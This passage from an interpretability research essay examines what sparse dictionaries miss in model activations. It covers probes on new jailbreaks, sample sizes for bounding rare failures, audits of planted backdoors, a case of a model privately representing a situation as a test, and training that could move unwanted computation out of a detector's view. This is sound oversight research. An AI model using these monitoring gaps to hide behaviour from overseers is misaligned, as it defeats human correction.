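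Relevant data do not always help this much. In the DeepMind test, further training on chats reduced the reconstruction's loss on the harder prompts only from 0.048 to 0.039. Adding the probes' training prompts to the dictionary's training data made no significant difference. The two studies don't conflict, because this test measured a different outcome, a probe's accuracy on new jailbreaks. Together they suggest that suitable data can give a dictionary a feature it lacked, but the feature may still not cover attacks missing from that data.

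The best training method also depends on the aim. *Domain Specific SAEs* compared several ways of adapting a dictionary to a narrow subject. Training or fine-tuning a dictionary on that subject best preserved the model's next-token predictions. Another variant found features that were rarer on web text and less similar to the general dictionary's, and human raters preferred these features. Someone looking for rare safety-relevant features might reasonably choose the second variant even though it preserved predictions less well.

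The researcher should repeat every step on several kinds of unusual input, such as new jailbreaks, other languages and long agent transcripts, using the probes and closures already fitted on ordinary text. The researcher can then refit them on part of the unusual text. If the original closure fails and the refitted one works, the features still carry enough information but their relation to the error has changed. If the refitted one also fails, the error probably contains something new.

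Checking Dorrell's conditions first could show which inputs are most suspect.

### How many samples a rare failure takes

Suppose a closure fails on a fraction p of inputs. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent random samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

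Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 samples with no failures. If the model then handled a million requests a day, up to ten failures a day would still be consistent with that result.

The tests described above are far smaller. If a probe made no mistakes on 3,850 prompts, the number in the harder DeepMind test, its failure rate on prompts of that kind could still be about one in 1,300. If it made none on the 300 altered prompts that Kantamneni and colleagues used for each task, the rate could still be one in 100.

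Running 300,000 prompts is feasible for a small model, since each needs only one run with x and one with c. Meeting the formula's assumptions is harder. The samples must be independent, which 300,000 tokens from 300 conversations are not, because tokens in the same conversation have much in common. None of the prompts can have been used to fit the closure. The researcher also has to define a failure beforehand, for example as a prediction that is off by more than 1 in the log-odds of refusing.

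The 3/n bound also assumes that the test detects every failure. If it detects only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. A single observed failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the same guarantee would then take about 470,000 samples.

Concentrating on suspicious inputs can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose all failures occur within a class of prompts that makes up 0.1% of traffic. Then 300 samples from that class with no failures bound its failure rate at 1%, and so the overall rate at 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Sampling from all traffic would take a thousand times as many samples to reach the same bound. But the bound holds only if there are no failures outside the class, which the 300 samples cannot show.

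None of this protects against an attacker, who does not choose prompts at random. If one prompt in a billion makes the closure fail, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. The useful evidence about attacks is how much effort people and automated searches have put into finding a failure, and that gives no comparable bound.

### Trying the procedure on planted behaviour

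A clean result means little if the procedure would have missed a real problem. Deliberately planting a problem in a model is one way to test this. One team trains the model to behave badly when a secret trigger appears, and trains a dictionary on text without the trigger. A second team then runs the procedure without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. The second team should also examine models with nothing planted, to measure false alarms.

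Suppose the second team finds the planted behaviour in all ten models. The 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is still about 26%, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The 3/n approximation is too rough for so few samples. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, since someone designed them to be distinct.

Nobody appears to have measured how much of a planted behaviour passes through the dictionary error. Recent audits show that researchers can find hidden behaviour with other tools. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. On a benchmark that used an intentionally misaligned model, AI agents with this tool did better than agents with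 baseline tools, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test, although its output didn't mention this.

This method has its own error, the difference between the original activation and the one rebuilt from the description. That difference includes whatever the description leaves out, so the same tests apply. Swapping the errors of two activations would show whether the missing part affects the model's behaviour.

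In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the network's own MLP neurons instead of a dictionary. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons leave no reconstruction error, but an auditor who examines only some of them leaves the rest unexplained.

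### What developers now rely on

The poor results on harmful intent and similar findings elsewhere led Google DeepMind's team to deprioritize research on sparse dictionaries in 2025. Smith and colleagues still recommend dictionaries for exploring mysterious failures, and say it is hard to tell which flaws are fundamental and which are fixable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's broader move away from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems on which it can measure progress directly.

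Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the team wants monitors that inspect activations directly.

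A monitor that reads the full activation receives both c and e, so it has access to information the dictionary misses. This makes it better than a dictionary for detecting something known in advance. But Lindsey also describes investigations into why a model misbehaved, and detection alone doesn't explain that. An investigator who uses a dictionary to trace the causes still needs to know whether the error contains an important cause.

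Some researchers think the field should drop dictionaries. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that people misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons in modern networks are understandable as they are. He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, the dictionary error is partly an artefact of an unnecessary tool, and finding safety-relevant information in the error would be a reason to look at the neurons. The probes and swaps are useful whether or not he is right, because they measure how much a particular dictionary misses.

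### When training changes what the dictionary misses

Developers can change a network by retraining it, and the training may depend on what their tools measure, whereas writing a closure for small eddies does not change the eddies.

Suppose a developer uses dictionary features to detect an unwanted behaviour and trains the model until the detector no longer fires. The training may remove the behaviour, or it may move the computation behind it into directions that the dictionary does not reconstruct. Both changes satisfy the training objective, so the second can happen if it is easier to reach, even when the model has no intention of hiding anything. Choosing among several finished models by their detector scores could have a similar, weaker effect.

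In that case, the size of the error might hardly change while its contents became much more important. A closure fitted before the training could also fail without warning, because the relation between the features and the error would have changed. The procedure's results therefore apply only to the version of the model the researcher tested.

Developers can reduce this risk by using separate tools for training and checking. After each round of training, they could train new dictionaries from different random seeds and on different text, then use them to repeat the probes, swaps and closure tests. The new dictionaries may miss some of the same things as the old ones, so developers should also put planted behaviours through the same training and check that the tests still detect them.
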